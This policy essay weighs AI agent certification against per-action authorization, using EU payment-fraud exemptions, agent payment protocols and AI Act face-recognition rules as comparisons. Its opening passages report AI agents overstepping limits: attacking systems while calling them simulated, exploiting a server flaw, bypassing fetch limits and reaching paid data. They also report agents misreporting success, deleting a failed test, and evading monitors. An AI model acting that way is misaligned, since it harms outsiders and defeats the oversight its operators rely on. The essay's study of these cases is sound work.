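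A model can also mistake real work for a test. During its attack, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same outputs without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anthropic then reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If a model takes more risks when it says it is in a simulation, a certifier also needs to know how readily it will describe real systems as simulated.

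Measuring agents in actual use, rather than in a staged exercise, avoids some of these problems, as the portable instruments did for cars. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success, and about 2% a severe case of evading monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format and reported the conversion as complete. But a study like this can be done only once agents are in use, and it finds harm only after it has happened.

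### Unintended actions on real websites

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) describes milder cases than the break-ins. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact, notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

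Some of these actions took place during tests, which creates a dilemma for certifiers. Testing an agent on the live internet is closer to deployment, but the agent's mistakes affect real people. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That protects outsiders but makes the tests less like the work agents do after release.

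A policy gate could have stopped the form if its rules covered sensitive forms on that site. The link shorteners are a harder case for action authorization alone. The fetching tool already had limits, and Claude found addresses that got past them. Each request might have looked ordinary on its own, so a gate might have allowed it. Certification has an advantage here because the tendency to work around a restriction is easier to see across many runs.

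### What certification can assess

An evaluator who watches an agent meet a hundred obstacles can learn whether it usually stops, asks or looks for a workaround. A gate that checks one tool call at a time has much less information about how the agent usually behaves.

Certification can also detect omissions. An agent that fails to report a suspicious supplier or silently drops a valid invoice makes no tool call for anyone to block. A tester who knows what a competent agent should have done can notice the missing action.

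Dangerous knowledge is another case. A model may be able to explain how to make a weapon in a series of answers that each look harmless, without using any tool. Testers can ask the whole series of questions before release. AIUC-1, the private certification standard for agents, requires guardrails against catastrophic misuse, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

The power to refuse approval also matters, because an agent that never enters service makes no payments, even if the gate that would check them is weak. Volkswagen explained its software only when regulators withheld permission to sell the next year's cars. The EU's AI Act likewise provides for conformity assessment before high-risk AI systems reach the market.

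Even with a good gate, the quality of the model affects how much harm gets through. Suppose a gate lets through 5% of dangerous actions. If one model proposes 10 harmful payments a day, about one gets through every two days. If another proposes 1,000, about 50 get through each day. Keeping the second model out would prevent more harm than most improvements to the gate.

This arithmetic assumes that the miss rate stays the same across models, which may not be true. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour. A certifier therefore has reason to test the model and its gate together.

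### Updates and retesting

The model behind an agent may change several times in a year, whereas a car's engine software may change a few times in the car's life, and a new model can behave quite differently from the old one. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI attack, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. This improvement could not have been predicted from a certificate based on tests of the older model, and the next version could take harmful actions more often.

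Changes around the model matter too. The AI Assurance Lab at UMass Chan Medical School may reassess a system after a new model or system version, material changes to prompts, or changes to the sources the system retrieves. The lab decides whether a limited reassessment is enough or the system needs a full one.

In July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which runs AIUC-1, gave a longer list in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation. The list includes new tools, higher transaction limits, a larger scale of use, changes in human oversight and new threats. AIUC generally prefers to retest only what a change affects, provided the company can show that the rest is unaffected. That should be feasible for a new spending limit but is much harder for a new model, since every decision the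 agent makes passes through the model.

Until a new version of the agent passes retesting, a company could keep the old one running, or it could tie the agent's permissions to the approved configuration so that an unapproved change suspends them. Neither is possible if the provider replaces the model without notice, so a certificate for the invoice agent should depend on a contract that requires the provider to give notice of changes.

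### Autonomy certificates

To get one of the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose, a developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent acts at a stated level of autonomy and no higher. A government institute, a nonprofit or a company would then check that claim with private tests.

They suggest measuring the level by how much help the agent needs:

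1. The agent attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches the pass mark, it belongs at the highest level, where users only observe.
2. If it falls short, a user approves or rejects its proposals, as at the next level down.
3. If it still falls short, the user adds advice and then closer collaboration in later rounds, until the agent passes.

An invoice agent built to wait for approval would fail the first round because it would never send a payment. It would pass once somebody started approving payments. Its certificate would then state that the agent asks before it pays, so the certification would cover whether actions get authorized at all. That is useful to know, but the agent may not ask in use as it did in the test. A gate at the bank connection blocks an unapproved payment whether or not the agent asks.

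The procedure measures how well an agent succeeds at tasks and how much help it needs, so an agent could qualify for its level while making rare but serious mistakes. Feng and colleagues also recognize that a level can imply more safety than it provides. They argue that an agent that needs only a simple approval from a user to complete a risky task is about as dangerous as one that needs no approval.

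The proposal sets no fixed term, so only a change to the agent or its environment would require renewal, and minor updates would go through a faster procedure. A newly discovered form of prompt injection would not by itself trigger a retest, because the agent would not have changed.

### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is already in use, and it tests an agent together with the controls around it. AIUC argues that assessing the underlying model alone cannot show whether a configured system is properly controlled. Sigman (2026), of the accredited auditing firm Schellman, writes in *What is AIUC-1?* that an assessment usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the company's safeguards, helps the company close them, and tests the agent for problems such as prompt injection, data leakage and unsafe tool calls. An audit of the evidence follows, and AIUC then issues the certificate.

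For an agent that can move money, the evidence may include a list of permitted tools, limits on transactions and a record of every tool call. Testers try to make the agent take unauthorized actions or reach restricted data. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control. A certified invoice agent could therefore have a gate that checks each payment, but the certification covers the agent's controls, not individual payments.

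Fin, which sells customer-service agents, says in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification* that the certificate lasts 12 months and that the technical tests must be repeated at least every three months to keep it valid. The certified company is mostly responsible for managing changes between tests. The standard requires the company to document which changes need formal approval and to test the system internally before deploying them. The longer list that AIUC sent to the Financial Stability Board was advice to regulators, not a set of automatic triggers in AIUC-1.

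The security specialist Lenny Zeltser questions the scheme's independence in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The vendor decides which agent to certify and chooses the auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss. This argument is plausible for insured losses, but weaker for harm to outsiders that no policy covers.

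AIUC itself says certification should inform an institution's judgement and never replace it. Zeltser recommends that buyers ask which model versions, tools and data flows the audit covered, and request the latest quarterly test results. Even those results can be out of date. If a vendor changes the model the day after a test, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day could take about 900,000 actions before the next test.

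## European payments exempted from individual checks

AIUC-1's quarterly tests measure how an agent responds to staged attacks. European payment law also requires a quarterly measurement, but of fraud in real payments. A bank or other payment provider with a low enough fraud rate may let customers make some online payments without first proving who they are. If its fraud rate stays too high, it has to require that proof again.

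The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which supplements the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) of 2015 and has applied since September 2019.

### Consent, authentication and the issuer's approval

Suppose a customer buys a 180-euro jacket online with a bank card. The payment usually goes through these steps:

1. The customer enters the card details and agrees to pay the shop 180 euros. This agreement is the payer's consent.
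2. The issuer, the bank that supplied the card, asks the customer to prove their identity, for example with a fingerprint in its phone app.
3. The shop's payment provider asks the issuer to approve the payment. The issuer checks that the card is active, that the money is available and that nothing suggests fraud, and then accepts or declines.
4. The money reaches the shop, often a day or more later.

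The identity check, called strong customer authentication, requires at least two elements from the categories of knowledge (such as a password), possession (such as a phone) and inherence (such as a fingerprint). The elements must be independent, so that compromising one doesn't compromise another. The provider must block further attempts, at least temporarily, after no more than five consecutive failures.

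The exemptions remove only this identity check. The customer still has to consent, and the issuer can still decline. The issuer's approval is an action authorization. Providers must also keep monitoring payments for stolen credentials and known types of fraud, and they may require authentication even when an exemption is available.

The card industry calls the issuer's approval "authorization", but EU law calls a payment authorized if the payer consented to it. A thief with stolen card details may get the issuer's approval without the cardholder's consent. Authentication is meant to prevent that, but it works less well when a scammer persuades the real cardholder to pay. The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) collect data on both kinds of fraud, and their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) acknowledges that an authenticated payment is not automatically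 an authorized one.

### Codes tied to the amount and payee

Online payments that need authentication also need dynamic linking. The customer must see the amount and the payee before confirming. Authentication then produces a code specific to both, and the provider may accept that code only once. Any change to the amount or payee makes the code invalid.

The regulation allows several technologies, including one-time passwords and digital signatures. In one simple design, the customer's phone computes

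c = f(k, amount, payee, n)

where k is a secret key that the phone shares with the bank and n is a number used only once. The bank repeats the calculation for the payment it receives. If malware has replaced the shop with a thief's account since the customer confirmed, the bank gets a different code and rejects the payment. The provider must protect the screen as well, because malware could otherwise display the shop's name while the phone computes a code for the thief.

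If the final amount is unknown, as when a hotel blocks money on a card as a deposit, the code must match the sum that the customer agreed to block. For a batch of payments, the code must match the total and the list of payees. A finance manager could therefore approve 40 supplier payments with one code. Adding a supplier or raising the total would void the code, but the regulation does not expressly require it to depend on how the total is divided among the suppliers.

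Dynamic linking protects a decision from later changes, but it gives no protection if the customer confirms a payment to a fraudulent shop. It could also bind approvals to agents' actions outside payments.

### Small payments and running totals

A provider may skip authentication for an online payment of up to 30 euros if the customer's earlier online payments since the last authentication total no more than 100 euros, or if there have been no more than five of them.

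Suppose a customer authenticates once and then makes a series of 25-euro purchases with a provider that uses the 100-euro limit. The first four total exactly 100 euros, so the fifth can go through without authentication. The first five total 125 euros, so the customer has to authenticate again for the sixth. On the regulation's wording, a customer could spend at most 130 euros between checks under this limit, with 100 euros in earlier payments and a final payment of 30. A provider that limits the number of payments instead could allow six payments of 30 euros, or 180 euros in total.

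The article's punctuation is ambiguous, and a very literal reader could treat the count of five as an alternative to the 30-euro limit as well. That reading would exempt large payments and contradict the rule's purpose. The European Commission wrote in its introduction to the regulation that the thresholds should cover only low-value online purchases.

A limit on the running total guards against someone splitting a large theft into small payments, which a limit on each payment alone would not stop. Contactless payments in shops have higher limits of 50 euros per payment and either 150 euros in total or five payments. The Commission set the online limits lower because it considered the risk slightly higher when the customer is not physically present.

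### Exemptions based on a provider's fraud rate

For larger online payments, a provider can use transaction risk analysis. The lower its measured fraud rate, the larger the payments it may exempt.

| Largest exempt payment | Maximum fraud rate for card payments | Fraud per 100,000 euros of card payments | Maximum fraud rate for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 euros | 0.13% | 130 euros | 0.015% |
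| 250 euros | 0.06% | 60 euros | 0.01% |
| 500 euros | 0.01% | 10 euros | 0.005% |

This exemption is not available above 500 euros, however little fraud a provider has. The provider calculates its rate separately for cards and credit transfers over a rolling period of 90 days:

fraud rate = value of unauthorized or fraudulent online payments ÷ value of all online payments of that type

Stolen money counts as fraud even if the provider later recovers it. The fraud rate covers both authenticated and exempt payments, so low fraud on authenticated payments can offset high fraud on exempt ones. If a provider authenticates 80% of its payments by value and has 0.02% fraud on them, it could have 0.20% fraud on the remaining 20% and still report an overall rate of 0.056%. That would let it exempt card payments of up to 250 euros. Supervisors can detect this because the provider must also record its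 fraud rate for each exemption and disclose it on request.

A provider with a good overall fraud rate must still give each payment below the threshold a risk score in real time, based partly on the customer's earlier spending. It must require authentication if it finds, for example, an abnormal spending pattern, unusual information about the customer's device, malware, or a payee in a high-risk location. An auditor reviews the method, the risk model and the reported fraud rates at least once a year. The auditor must come from outside the provider in the first year and at least every three years after that.

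The exemption therefore combines periodic approval of a risk model with an automated decision on each payment. It spares the customer an identity check, but it does not give a certified system blanket permission to make payments.

### How a provider gains and loses the exemption

Suppose a provider handles 200 million euros of online card payments each quarter. To exempt payments of up to 250 euros, it must keep fraud at or below 0.06%, or 120,000 euros a quarter. For payments of up to 100 euros, the limit is 260,000 euros.

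| Quarter | Fraud | Fraud rate | Consequence | Can the 180-euro jacket then be exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240,000 euros | 0.120% | The provider may exempt payments up to 100 euros | No |
| 2 | 110,000 euros | 0.055% | It may now exempt payments up to 250 euros | Yes |
| 3 | 150,000 euros | 0.075% | It must immediately tell its supervisor and explain how it will reduce the rate | Yes |
| 4 | 140,000 euros | 0.070% | After a second quarter above 0.06%, it must stop exempting payments above 100 euros | No |
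| 5 | 100,000 euros | 0.050% | It may resume after notifying its supervisor and giving evidence of the lower rate | Yes |

The provider keeps the exemption for payments up to 100 euros because its fraud rate stays below 0.13%. The regulation requires it to stop using the higher threshold only after two consecutive quarters above the limit, so excess fraud can continue for about six months. In the example, the excess fraud comes to 50,000 euros.

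A single fraudulent 180-euro purchase would raise the quarterly fraud rate by 0.00009 percentage points. The system is designed to control the average rate and to allow some individual mistakes.

### Limited and refundable losses

Accepting these mistakes is reasonable partly because each one is small. A fraudulent payment under the risk-analysis exemption can be at most 500 euros, compared with 8,400 euros for the invoice agent's payment.

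Under PSD2, a provider generally has to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. If the provider did not require strong authentication, the customer bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently. The EBA and ECB note that providers that use an exemption assume liability for unauthorized payments. These providers therefore have a financial reason to watch for fraud.

Not every victim gets a refund under these rules. Customers bore 38% of reported losses from card fraud in 2024. This figure includes authenticated payments, so it does not show that customers bore the losses from exempted ones. Providers covered more than 80% of card losses in Ireland, while customers often bore more than 70% in countries such as Slovakia and Hungary. The EBA and ECB suggest that some countries interpret "authorization" and "gross negligence" in ways that leave customers with more of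 the losses.

The fraud rate is also a fairly good measure because cardholders read their statements and complain about purchases they did not make. Without complaints, a provider's rate could be low because nobody had noticed the fraud. This is a serious problem for the invoice agent, because nobody would report a payment to the fictitious consultancy. A company that reduced its payment checks because it had measured little fraud might simply have failed to find it.

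### Fraud with and without authentication

Payment providers in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, reported 4.2 billion euros of fraud in 2024, 17% more than in 2023. This was about 0.002% of the value of all payments. The rate was 0.033% for cards and 0.091% for online card payments.

Within the EEA, card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it. Card fraud was 17 times as common in payments where the payee's provider was outside the EEA as in domestic payments. Authentication may not be mandatory outside the EEA. These comparisons suggest that authentication helps, but they don't measure its effect precisely, since payments to payees abroad differ from domestic ones in other ways.

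Fraud rates also differed according to why the provider had skipped authentication. The EBA and ECB give these rates for online card payments in the two halves of 2024:

| Reason for skipping authentication | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|
| Payee on the customer's trusted list | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Transaction risk analysis | 0.09% | 0.08% |
| Low value | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| Recurring payment | 0.14% | 0.13% |
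| Payment started by the shop under an earlier mandate | 0.15% | 0.12% |
| Other | 0.18% | 0.16% |

Payments that software exempted through risk analysis had about as much fraud as online card payments in general. Fraud rates were higher for recurring payments and payments started by the shop. Both kinds of payment are relevant to agents because the customer authenticates when setting up the arrangement, and later payments rely on that decision. The higher rates may come from the kinds of shops involved, so they do not establish that advance permission caused the fraud.

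The "other" category made up about a quarter of online card payments without authentication. The EBA and ECB want further investigation into whether providers are applying the rules correctly. Some payments that providers treat as outside the authentication requirement may be subject to it.

For credit transfers, unlike cards, fraud rates were higher when customers had authenticated. The EBA and ECB attribute this to the kinds of payments that require authentication, which are often larger or riskier and so more attractive to criminals. In 2024, 74% of credit transfer fraud by value involved manipulating the payer, for example by impersonating someone the victim trusts. The victim often sees the correct amount and payee and confirms them. Customers bore about 85% of credit transfer losses, and the average fraudulent transfer was 2,155 euros, compared with 76 euros for a fraudulent card payment.

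When the EBA (2025) announced these figures, it warned that new types of fraud often target exempt payments or manipulate customers into authenticating. Stricter authentication would address fraud that targets exempt payments but do little about fraud that manipulates customers.

### Company payments to suppliers

The invoice agent's 8,400-euro payment is too large for the low-value and risk-analysis exemptions, but other exemptions have no maximum amount. A customer can authenticate once to put a payee on a list of trusted beneficiaries, and the provider may then skip authentication for later payments to that payee. Adding or changing a payee requires authentication again, so for a company the individual check happens when it adds a supplier or changes a supplier's bank account on the list.

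Credit transfers to payees on a customer's list of trusted beneficiaries had a higher fraud rate than credit transfers overall. A trusted payee may be a scammer whom the customer was tricked into adding, and the exemption then makes the next payment to that scammer easier.

Companies can also use dedicated payment processes that are closed to consumers, if supervisors are satisfied that these are at least as secure as PSD2 requires. This is the closest the European rules come to letting certification replace authentication of each payment. Providers used this exemption most for online credit transfers, and the fraud rate was only about 0.0001%. The EBA and ECB caution that criminals are less likely to target such payments. A company could not assume the same rate after connecting an AI agent that reads emails from strangers, because the agent would give criminals a new way to attack the process.

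### Purchases by AI agents

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents. The current specification is *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, and two working groups at FIDO, an industry association for authentication standards, are continuing to standardize it. AP2 uses mandates, which are signed digital records of what an agent may buy and pay for. A checkout mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy the goods, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them.

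If the user is present, the shop first signs a checkout containing the items and price. The user sees this exact checkout and approves the purchase and the payment. The resulting "closed" mandates include a digest of the checkout, so if an agent changes the order afterwards, the approval no longer matches it. This closely resembles dynamic linking.

Users can also authorize a purchase in advance. Worldline's *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, a payment processor's guide, gives the example of limited-edition sneakers that go on sale next Tuesday. The user tells an agent to buy them from a named shop if they cost less than 250 euros. In version 0.2, the purchase works as follows:

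1. The agent writes down the limits and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary software controls without a language model.
2. The user reads and signs the limits, creating "open" mandates. These name the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent cannot use them, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. When the sneakers go on sale, the shop signs the actual checkout. The agent uses its own key to sign closed mandates for that checkout.
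4. The shop checks the purchase against the user's limits. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment before releasing a credential to pay with.

All these checks must run in deterministic code because the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. Earlier versions called the advance permission an "intent mandate", which Worldline's guide still does. At the protocol's launch, Google gave the example of a traveller who sets a budget, lets an agent arrange flights and a hotel, and approves both bookings together, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Buying concert tickets that may sell out in minutes was an example of a purchase with nobody present.

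Like the payroll credential at Terminal 3, the open mandate becomes part of an action authorization only when software checks the purchase against the mandate's limits. Neither the mandate nor the check certifies the agent's model. An error-prone agent could buy the sneakers in the wrong size for 249 euros and pass every check, unless the user had also specified the size. Worldline tells shops that the signed mandate gives them "cryptographic certainty" that the agent is authorized to act. The signature can show what the user permitted, but the user may have wanted something narrower.

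Repeated purchases are harder to control. AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous one, so that it cannot use one permission for several checkouts. But this rule relies on the agent to obey it, and the agent may be the attacker. The company that releases payment credentials is better placed to enforce the rule because it sees each request. *Provable Authority* proposes a stronger control for company payments, in which software reserves part of the budget before issuing a payment credential. An agent can then act alone within its delegated limits, but a person must approve a new payee, a higher value or an irreversible payment method.

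AP2 limits losses and preserves evidence, but it lacks other protections that support the European exemptions. It does not withdraw an agent's freedom when fraud exceeds a set rate. The signed mandates and receipts can show what the user and the companies saw, but the specification leaves dispute resolution procedures to others. A user whose agent bought the wrong thing within the limits might have trouble claiming that the payment was unauthorized.

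An open mandate may not satisfy dynamic linking either. The sneaker mandate names a shop and a maximum price, so it is somewhat like agreeing to a blocked amount at a hotel. A mandate to buy a suitable jacket from any shop names no payee, and the 2018 regulation requires the code to match a payee the payer has agreed to. A provider could ask the user to authenticate when the agent finds the jacket, or use an exemption if the price is low enough. Risk analysis might be less reliable for these purchases because it is based partly on the customer's usual behaviour and device, and an agent may shop at odd hours from a data centre.

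### The new Payment Services Regulation

The EU is replacing the law behind these rules. Negotiators from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on a Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. The member states' ambassadors approved the agreement on 22 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). Berryman reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) that the Council adopted its formal position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. Parliament still had to approve the regulation before it could be signed and published.

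The regulation will enter into force 20 days after publication and apply 21 months later, according to HSF Kramer's *The new EU payments rulebook*. Even if the EU publishes it in December 2026, most of it will not apply until autumn 2028. The regulation will strengthen payment monitoring and make a provider's failure to monitor relevant to refunds, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. That could help some victims whom authentication does not protect.

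Strong customer authentication will remain part of the law, but the detailed rules may change. Most of the new technical standards are due 12 to 18 months after the regulation enters into force, according to PwC Legal's *EU's new payments framework* (2026). Until the new rules apply, providers still have to meet the 2018 fraud-rate limits, whether a person or an agent chose the item.

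## Police face recognition under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires police to get permission from a judge or another independent authority each time they use face recognition for a live search in a public place. They need this permission however accurate their software is, whereas European payment providers can skip some identity checks if their fraud rate is low enough. The Act also regulates the software as a product, so a lawful search will eventually depend on approval of both the software and the individual search.

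These rules concern remote biometric identification, in which software compares people's faces, voices or other features with a database, usually at a distance and without their active involvement. A passport gate falls outside the restrictions on live searches because it only compares a traveller's face with the photograph in their own passport. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* uses a concert to explain the difference between live and later identification. Screening visitors as they arrive is live identification, but looser rules apply if police run the software on recordings after an incident at the concert.

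### Approval of the system

The Act classes remote biometric identification systems as high-risk. Before selling one, the provider (usually the company that developed it) has to show through a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements on issues such as bias, accuracy and vulnerability to attack.

The European Commission's *Article 43* gives two routes for assessing a system. A provider that has fully applied official European standards or specifications may assess its own system. Otherwise, an outside body must examine the provider's technical documents and quality management. For a police system, that body is the national regulator, the market surveillance authority. Once the standards exist, a company could certify its own police face recognition system.

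The system also goes into an EU database, although entries for police systems are not public. The provider must monitor the system after sale. Article 26 of the Act requires the police force to monitor it too, and to suspend use and alert the provider and the regulator if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment do not count as substantial.

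These rules resemble those for approving cars and radios, but most do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the main requirements for biometric systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards were late. It did not postpone the section on conformity assessment, but there is little to assess until the requirements apply. The limits on live searches have applied since 2 February 2025, so police already need authorization for each live search, even though product approval is not yet fully in place.

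If a company lawfully sells one unit of a design before the December 2027 date, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without a new assessment. Providers and public authorities must bring such systems into compliance by 2 August 2030. The regulation gives the 2030 date in its paragraph on systems already on the market, which suggests that new designs must comply from December 2027. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, instead lists 2030 as the deadline for all high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

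### A search for one suspect

The Commission gives an example of a search that the Act may allow. Police have a photograph of a man wanted under a European Arrest Warrant for drug trafficking and have reason to believe that he will attend a city festival, so they want to use live face recognition at the entrances.

The search first needs a permitted purpose. Article 5, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, allows police to use live face recognition to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find people suspected of certain serious crimes. Drug trafficking is on the list of crimes, but only qualifies where it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. Police could not use live face recognition to find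 a shoplifter or to check the festival crowd against every outstanding warrant.

The country must also have a law that allows live searches. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the Act's exceptions are not a legal basis in themselves. A country can allow these searches for fewer purposes and crimes than the Act does, or not allow them at all.

Next, the police must have completed a fundamental rights impact assessment. It describes the system and its accuracy, the database of faces, the people searches may affect, and how someone can complain about a wrong identification. The Commission expects the police to write the assessment in general terms before the system first enters service, so one assessment can support many searches. The police must also have registered the system.

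The police then send a reasoned request for the festival search to a judge or an independent administrative authority. The judge must be satisfied, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the search is necessary and proportionate. To decide this, the judge weighs the harm that could follow without the search against its consequences for everyone it affects. The search must also be limited to the time, place and people strictly necessary. According to the Commission, the area should not normally be an entire city, and the period cannot be indefinite. The judge might allow cameras at the festival entrances from Friday to Sunday to look for this one man.

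Whoever authorizes the search must be independent of the police who carry it out. The Commission cites an EU court ruling that a public prosecutor involved in an investigation was not independent, and suggests the same reasoning excludes investigating judges who supervise the police work in question. Clark and Wilson similarly barred people who certified a procedure from running it.

### What counts as one use

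The Act requires authorization for "each use". In the Commission's example, police install cameras capable of face recognition at a city's main railway station. They can do this without a judge's permission, but they need it to switch on live identification when they have concrete indications that a terrorist will arrive by train.

A use is therefore an operation with limits that can include a very large number of comparisons. If 40,000 people enter the festival, the software may compare 40,000 faces with the suspect's under one authorization. A spectrum access system's permission to transmit is similarly broad. But if the police learn on Saturday that the suspect has gone to another city, their authorization for the festival entrances does not let them search for him there.

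### Urgent searches and refusals

Police may start without authorization in an urgent case. The European Commission's *Recital 35* limits this to when it is "effectively and objectively impossible" to get permission first. Police must keep the use to the absolute minimum. They must also request authorization without undue delay, and within 24 hours, and explain why they could not ask earlier. They may also start before registering the system if they register it without undue delay. The Commission suggests that registration within 24 hours might be reasonable after an attack by a live shooter.

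If the judge refuses, the police must stop using the system immediately and delete the images it collected, along with its results. They may keep material they lawfully obtained under another law. Article 5 sets a deadline for the request but none for the judge's answer, and deleting a match does not reverse an arrest officers have already made because of it.

### Searches of recorded footage

Article 26(10) of the Act covers police who use face recognition on recordings to search for someone suspected or convicted of a crime. Its conditions are weaker than those for live searches.

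| | Live search | Search of recordings |
|---|---|---|
| When police must request authorization | Before the search, or within 24 hours in an urgent case | Before the search, or without undue delay and within 48 hours |
| Must the case be urgent for a later request? | Yes | No |
| Who decides | A judge or an independent administrative authority | A judge or an administrative authority whose decisions courts can review |
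| Searches that need no authorization | None | The first identification of a potential suspect, based on verifiable facts directly linked to the crime |
| After a refusal | Stop, and delete the data and results | Stop, and delete the linked personal data |

Suppose a camera records a stabbing at the concert and nobody recognizes the attacker. Police would not need authorization to compare the attacker's face with a database of photographs, because this is a first identification. Once they have a name, they would need authorization to search recordings from the city's stations for that person. Police must limit each use to what is strictly necessary to investigate a specific crime, and must document it in the case file. They cannot search recordings unless the search is linked to a crime, the threat of one, or a missing person.

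The Omnibus postponed the part of the Act containing this rule until December 2027. Older systems used by public authorities have until August 2030, so a police force that already searches recordings with face recognition may not need authorization under the AI Act until then, although national law may require it sooner.

### Confirming a match

Even an authorized search can identify the wrong person. If the software wrongly matches one face in 10,000, it will produce about four false matches among the 40,000 festival visitors. Only one match can be correct, and only if the suspect attends. An error rate that looks impressive in a conformity assessment could still mean that most of the people the software flags are innocent.

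The Act therefore prohibits any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person that relies solely on the system's output. The fifth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 14* is stricter. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule is also due to apply from December 2027. Until then, the ban on relying solely on the output still requires more than a match, but not confirmation by two people.

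The two-person rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Legislatures can therefore exempt the officials most likely to detain someone because of a match.

Under a recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the two people may also work for the same organization, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The separation of duties is weak if both officers look at the same blurred picture and expect the software to be right. Independent checks, such as comparing the picture and then asking the person for identification, would be stronger. Studies of people who approve coding agents' requests suggest that repetition may weaken the two-person check further.

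The complete scheme involves separate decisions about the system, the deployment and the person:

| What is approved | Who decides | What the decision covers |
|---|---|---|
| The system | The provider or the market surveillance authority | Every unit of the design, until a substantial modification |
| The deployment | A judge or an independent authority | One live search, within limits of time, place and person |
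| Action against a person | Two trained people, unless an exemption applies | One identification |

Approving the system is model certification. The judge's decision authorizes an action if the whole search counts as one action, and confirming a match authorizes the narrower action of stopping or arresting someone. The rights assessment falls between certification and the judge's decision in scope, because it concerns one police force's use of the system but can cover many searches. A company could govern its invoice agent the same way by approving the agent, then a monthly payment run with a budget and a list of suppliers, and finally each unusual payment.

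### Why approval of the product was not enough

The Act's introductory recitals give several reasons for restricting live searches. Inaccurate systems can discriminate by age, ethnicity, race, sex or disability, and live use leaves little time to check or correct a result. Better testing could reduce these errors. Another reason is that live identification can make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from attending public assemblies. Greater accuracy would not solve this problem and could make it worse, because error-free software could identify everyone at a demonstration.

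Whether a search is justified also depends on facts outside the product, such as the arrest warrant and the information that the suspect will be at the festival. Police could use the same camera and software to find a kidnapped child or to record who attended a political meeting. Article 5 therefore restricts police use of live identification but leaves companies free to sell the systems.

Outside permission also matters more here than for many business uses of AI. A company that certifies a careless invoice agent loses mostly its own money, but when police deploy face recognition, the loss of privacy falls largely on passers-by who had no say in choosing the system. It makes sense to give the decision to someone who does not benefit directly from the search.

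### Doubts about the exceptions and the judges

Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas argue in Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) that the exceptions are vague and the safeguards insufficient. The Act allows police to use live identification only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". Police trying to prevent an attack may not know who that is, so they could target people who are not formally suspects. The Commission's guidelines, published two months later, partly confirm this concern. They allow police to search for an unknown attacker from a terrorist group if police have assembled a database of the group's members. This rules out a search of the whole population, but the database can include members who have no part in the attack.

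Giannini and Tas also object that countries define the listed crimes differently, so the same conduct may justify a live search in one country but not in another. They doubt that the weaker rules for recordings make sense, because recordings give police more data and more time, and people may avoid a protest if police can identify them months later. The non-public register makes outside scrutiny harder. Civil society groups question whether rights assessments will mean much when the police can write them without consulting outsiders.

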